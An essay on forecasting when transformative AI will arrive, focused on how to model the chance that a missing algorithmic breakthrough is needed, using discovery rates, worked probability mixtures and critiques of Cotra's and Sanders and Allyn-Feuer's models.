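Forecasters have to estimate how likely it is that current ideas will fall short, and how long a replacement would take to find, before anyone has run a three-month trial of continual learning. Ahuja and Schmidt list "paradigm shift" twice in their table of objections to Cotra's work, with opposite effects. Jennifer Lin thinks it could add well over 30 years to the forecast, while Yudkowsky thinks it would shorten the forecast drastically. Both doubt that transformative AI will come from scaling up existing methods, so a forecaster can't tell from that doubt alone which way to move the date.

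### Cotra's shrinking reserve

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a passage in which Cotra distinguishes steady algorithmic progress from breakthroughs, which reduce the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

In Cotra's model, steady progress lowers the compute requirement of each anchor, while breakthroughs reduce the probability that the requirement lies beyond every anchor. She sets that probability at 10 per cent and lets it fall to 3 per cent by 2100, dividing the other seven points among the six anchors in proportion to their weights. So if an idea is missing, she gives researchers a 70 per cent chance of finding it by the end of the century, equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.5 per cent a year.

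Because the reserve shrinks, the highest probability she can give to TAI by 2100 rises from 90 to 97 per cent. Her median barely changes, because a reserve shrinking at a constant rate would still be above 6 per cent in 2050.

A clear advantage of the method is that a discovery doesn't produce TAI by itself. The probability it releases goes back to the anchors, and developers still have to be able to afford the compute. But a discovery can only make an impossible project possible at the cost the anchors already implied. It can't make TAI much cheaper in the cases where an anchor was already right. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky allowed that a breakthrough could bring TAI much sooner than the model implies, and that tasks models can't learn by trial and error could make it arrive much later.

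Some forecasters leave the missing idea out of the model and adjust the answer afterwards. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model, including very low spending estimates that real training runs soon exceeded. The tournament's forecasters expected TAI even later than their own figures implied. They must have had some further obstacle in mind, but we can't tell from this kind of adjustment how much of it is for a missing idea and how much is for regulation, slow adoption or caution.

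### One factor in a long product

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer (2023) treated the missing idea as one of about ten requirements that must all be met by 2043. Their target was AI that can do nearly any human task for $25 an hour or less, a higher standard than TAI. They gave a 60 per cent chance that researchers would invent the necessary algorithms in time, a 40 per cent chance that AI systems would then be able to learn quickly enough, and a 16 per cent chance that running them would be cheap enough. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 3.8 per cent, and including the remaining requirements lowers the result to 0.4 per cent.

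A commenter asked what the 60 per cent referred to. One reading was that it left a 40 per cent chance that no amount of time and compute would be enough with the algorithms of 2043, which the commenter found surprising to believe even about the algorithms of 2023. On a weaker reading, it was unclear why the forecast had separate later factors for time and compute. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer answered that they meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute".

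That answer makes the overlap worse, because a realistic algorithm must already learn fast enough and run on affordable hardware. The 40 per cent factor also concerns a new training method, which lets many copies of a system learn in parallel instead of gaining experience in sequence. A reader would expect "all the fundamental algorithmic improvements" to include that method. If the learning and cost factors were entirely redundant, removing them would raise the answer from 0.4 per cent to about 6 per cent. The true correction is smaller, because $25 an hour is a stricter test than "realistic".

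The commenter objected more broadly that multiplying the probabilities lowers the estimate for every requirement AI might miss but never raises it for one AI might exceed. Very efficient software, for example, can make up for expensive chips. The commenter compared this to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average at 1 in 32, on the grounds that each of the five has to be above its own average. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer denied making this mistake. Each of their probabilities assumes that the earlier requirements have been met, and they said that some would be far lower otherwise.

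This defence is correct in principle, but it is hard for a forecaster to apply. To estimate the cost factor properly, they have to imagine a world in which researchers have found the algorithms and the fast training methods, and then judge what computation costs in that world. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer conceded that the learning factor depends heavily on when the algorithms are invented. There would be plenty of time for training before 2043 if the algorithms arrived in 2025, but very little if they arrived in 2038. To give a single percentage, the forecaster has to average over all the possible dates.

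### Yearly rates and the cases behind them

A rate of discovery avoids that problem because it gives a probability for every date. If a breakthrough has a constant yearly rate r, the chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − e^(−rt).

At a constant rate of 5 per cent a year, the probability that the missing idea has been found is 39 per cent after ten years and 63 per cent after twenty. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's estimate of 60 per cent over the two decades to 2043 corresponds to a rate of about 4.6 per cent a year, three times the rate implied by Cotra's settings.

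The obvious way to choose r is to divide the number of past breakthroughs by the number of years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds only two kinks in the history of AI, one around 2010, when training runs began to grow much faster, and one around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Astral Codex Ten's family tree of discoveries, from neural networks to reasoning models, has four main branches, three of them since 2010. The rates below are calculated from these counts, and nobody has offered them as forecasts.

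| What counts as a breakthrough | Period | Number | Rate per year | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinks in the trend | Mid-1950s to 2026 | 2 | 2.9% | 25% |
| Branches of the family tree | Mid-1950s to 2026 | 4 | 5.7% | 44% |
| Kinks in the trend | 2010 to 2026 | 2 | 12.5% | 71% |
| Branches of the family tree | 2010 to 2026 | 3 | 18.8% | 85% |

The ten-year chance ranges from 25 to 85 per cent, depending on which cases are counted. Some of that range is an artefact, because a period that opens with a success in 2010 will show a high rate. Leaving that success out lowers the last two rates to about 6 and 12.5 per cent. The rest comes from a real disagreement about whether the field's record before 2010, when it had few researchers and slow computers, is evidence about the field now.

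Alexander finds no paradigm shifts in Yudkowsky's stricter sense. Six years without one since Cotra's forecast is weak evidence, because even if the chance of one were 11 or 12 per cent a year, none would happen in six years about half the time.

A more serious problem is that all these counts measure how often the field finds something important, while the forecaster needs to know how soon it will find one particular thing. The transformer, for example, was a great success but didn't give models the ability to keep learning on the job. A list of past breakthroughs also leaves out the problems nobody has solved.

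Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the chance of solving a specific problem that no one has solved yet. After n years of failure, it puts the chance of success within the next ten years at 10 / (n + 11). If researchers have worked on a problem for 35 years, the chance is 22 per cent. Someone might argue that only the six years since GPT-3 should count, because before then there was no general model to which anyone could add the missing ability, and that would raise the chance to 59 per cent. The formula can't determine when serious work began, and most of the dispute over continual learning is about that date.

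A yearly rate between 1 and 10 per cent therefore seems defensible for a single named idea, and the evidence does little to narrow that range. Forecasters should at least run the calculation with both 1 and 10 per cent.

### A worked mixture

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of TAI within ten years. They give a 60 per cent chance that current ideas, including ordinary refinements, are enough. If they are enough, the forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that developers will have the necessary compute within the decade. If they aren't, one breakthrough is needed, and it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. All the numbers are invented.

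The scaling route contributes 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. The breakthrough contributes 0.4 × 0.39, or about 16 per cent. The total is 58 per cent.

If two ideas are missing, and researchers can't start on the second until they have the first, the chance of finding both within ten years is only 9 per cent. The total probability falls to 46 per cent, twelve points lower than with one missing idea. Assuming that nobody finds the missing ideas within the decade lowers it by only four more points, to 42 per cent. Over ten years, a forecaster who expects a series of hard discoveries can therefore treat the missing-idea case as failure without much error. They can't do so over 40 years, because the chance of finding both ideas is by then 59 per cent.

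A breakthrough could also bring TAI sooner where current ideas suffice, which the calculation has so far left out. Researchers keep looking for better methods even when the present ones would eventually work. If the compute for current ideas won't be affordable until 2045, for example, a new method in 2032 could still bring TAI a decade early. If such methods arrive at the same 5 per cent rate, the chance of TAI where current ideas suffice rises from 70 to 82 per cent, and the total chance from 58 to 65 per cent.

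This is Yudkowsky's argument that either route can arrive first, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes as a disjunction.

With both routes open, the calculation simplifies. TAI fails to arrive only if scaling fails and nobody makes the breakthrough, so

P = 1 − (1 − qc) × e^(−rt),

where q is the probability that current ideas suffice and c is the probability of enough compute if they do. The table shows how the four treatments respond to different values of q, with c at 70 per cent and r at 5 per cent a year.

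| Treatment of a missing idea | Current ideas suffice: 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| Two breakthroughs in succession | 58% | 46% | 33% |
| One breakthrough | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| One breakthrough, which can also overtake scaling | 73% | 65% | 56% |

Suppose a forecaster's confidence that current ideas are enough falls from 80 per cent to 40. If the forecast treats needing a new idea as failure, the probability of transformative AI by a given date halves. If the forecast allows for success through either current ideas or a new one, the probability falls by 17 percentage points. Much of the argument over whether scaling is enough therefore matters less to the date than participants tend to assume, unless they also think the missing idea is very hard to find.

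The formula also shows how Lin and Yudkowsky can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two people both think there is only a 10 per cent chance that current ideas are enough. One of them puts the chance of finding a replacement at 1 per cent a year, which gives a 16 per cent chance of TAI within the decade. If the other puts it at 10 per cent a year, the result is 66 per cent, slightly higher than for the forecaster who thought current ideas would probably be enough.

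Using one rate for both situations is a convenience. A new idea has to supply the missing ability if there is one, but if only compute is short, it has to save enough compute to close the gap, which is easy if the gap is one order of magnitude and much harder if it is six. The 65 per cent is too high if most useful discoveries would save only a little compute, or if the forecaster has already included those savings elsewhere.

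### Counting an idea twice

Forecasts usually count new ideas in E(t), the gain in algorithmic efficiency. For language models, any measurement of that gain that begins before 2017 includes the transformer's contribution. A forecaster who extends the measured trend and then adds a breakthrough rate based partly on the transformer counts the transformer twice.

Suppose six orders of magnitude of effective compute remain. If physical compute grows 2.3-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows by 0.84 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in about seven years. If half of the algorithmic gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from rare large discoveries, refinement alone adds 0.24 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.48, and closing the gap takes ten years. A forecaster who models the large discoveries separately has to use the slower rate for the scaling route.

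Genewein and colleagues believe that many small changes produced most of the past gain, in which case subtracting the large changes would remove little of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two large changes produced nearly all of the gain. If so, subtracting those two would leave very little steady progress.

The error is easy to find if the forecaster lists the discoveries behind the yearly rate and checks whether any fall within the period used to measure E(t). It is harder to spot in a borrowed model. Davidson's framework, as Open Philanthropy summarizes it, already counts all algorithmic progress as effective compute, including discoveries that only reduce the compute needed for training. A forecaster can reasonably add a breakthrough to that framework only if it supplies an ability that no amount of effective compute would provide.

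### Routes that depend on the same chips

The formula multiplies the chance that scaling fails by the chance that nobody makes the breakthrough. This is valid only if the two are independent, and they probably aren't, because researchers test new ideas on the same chips that developers use for training. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year and that spending on it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these would let researchers run nearly four times as many experiments of a given size each year as the year before. If spending stalls, researchers lose most of that growth just as the largest training runs stop growing.

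The size of experiments matters as well as their number, because a laboratory that can run only small ones may discard an idea whose advantage, like the transformer's, grows with scale.

In a rough calculation, investment is equally likely to boom or stall. The chance of enough compute is 90 per cent in a boom and 50 per cent in a stall, and the discovery rate is 8 and 2 per cent a year respectively. These average to the same 70 and 5 per cent as before. But the chance of TAI within ten years is 79 per cent in a boom and 43 per cent in a stall, for an average of 61 per cent instead of 65. A forecaster who used only averages would come close to the overall figure but miss how much the chance of TAI depends on whether spending on chips keeps growing, which can be observed.

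Shared causes raise the overall probability in a product like Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's, where every requirement has to be met, because one factor can help with several requirements at once. They lower it where either of two routes is enough, because one factor can block both.

A forecaster has made this mistake if their yearly rate for 2035 is the same whether or not they expect the chip boom to last until then.

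### Research done by AI

Almost every count of past breakthroughs covers discoveries that people made. If AI systems take over part of the research, the rate of discovery could rise during the forecast period. In the worked example, if r starts at 5 per cent and doubles over the ten years, the probability with both routes open rises from 65 to 72 per cent. If r doubles every five years, the probability rises to 80 per cent.

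The evidence of 2026 makes a constant rate hard to defend, but it doesn't show how fast the rate is rising. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and candidate refutations of a well-known hypothesis about how long hard problems take to solve. Systems that produce such work can clearly have ideas that their developers didn't give them. But Genewein and colleagues also say that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

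Mathematics is also a favourable case because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing whether a new way of learning works at scale requires training a large model. If AI systems propose a thousand times more ideas but a laboratory can test only four times more, the rate of discovery may rise by a factor closer to four, plus whatever the systems gain by choosing better ideas to test.

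Much of AI's contribution so far belongs in E(t), not r. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that have found faster methods for multiplying matrices and improved the circuits of production chips, and they think it plausible that reasoning models already help create training data for their successors. These advances make present methods more efficient. Treating them as evidence that a conceptual breakthrough is close would confuse the two kinds of progress that Cotra separated.

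Even people who study the effect full time rely on judgement to estimate its size. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project changed its median forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to better modelling of the automation of AI research, and less to new evidence.

### From discovery to use

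The worked example also assumes that TAI arrives on the day of the discovery. But GPT-3 came three years after the transformer, and reasoning models came about two years after researchers learned that writing out steps helps. With a three-year delay, a breakthrough must come in the first seven years of the decade to lead to TAI by the end of it. The chance of that is 30 per cent, down from 39, and the total with both routes open falls from 65 to 59 per cent. If two ideas are necessary and each takes three years to develop before work on the next can begin, the missing-idea case adds less than one percentage point to the total.

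Three years may be too short, because a new way of learning might need differently designed chips or experience nobody has collected. In reply to the commenter, Sanders and Allyn-Feuer pointed to self-driving cars, whose developers have had to run real fleets for millions of miles because simulated roads aren't accurate enough and mistakes on real ones are expensive. Any skill a system has to practise in the physical world could cause the same delay.

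The delay could also be shorter than the history suggests, or partly over. Developers now have clusters of a hundred thousand chips on which to run a better algorithm, which they didn't have in 2017. If the missing idea has already been published but nobody has tried it at scale, the forecaster's yearly rate should be the chance that somebody does so in a given year, which depends much more on budgets than on new insights.
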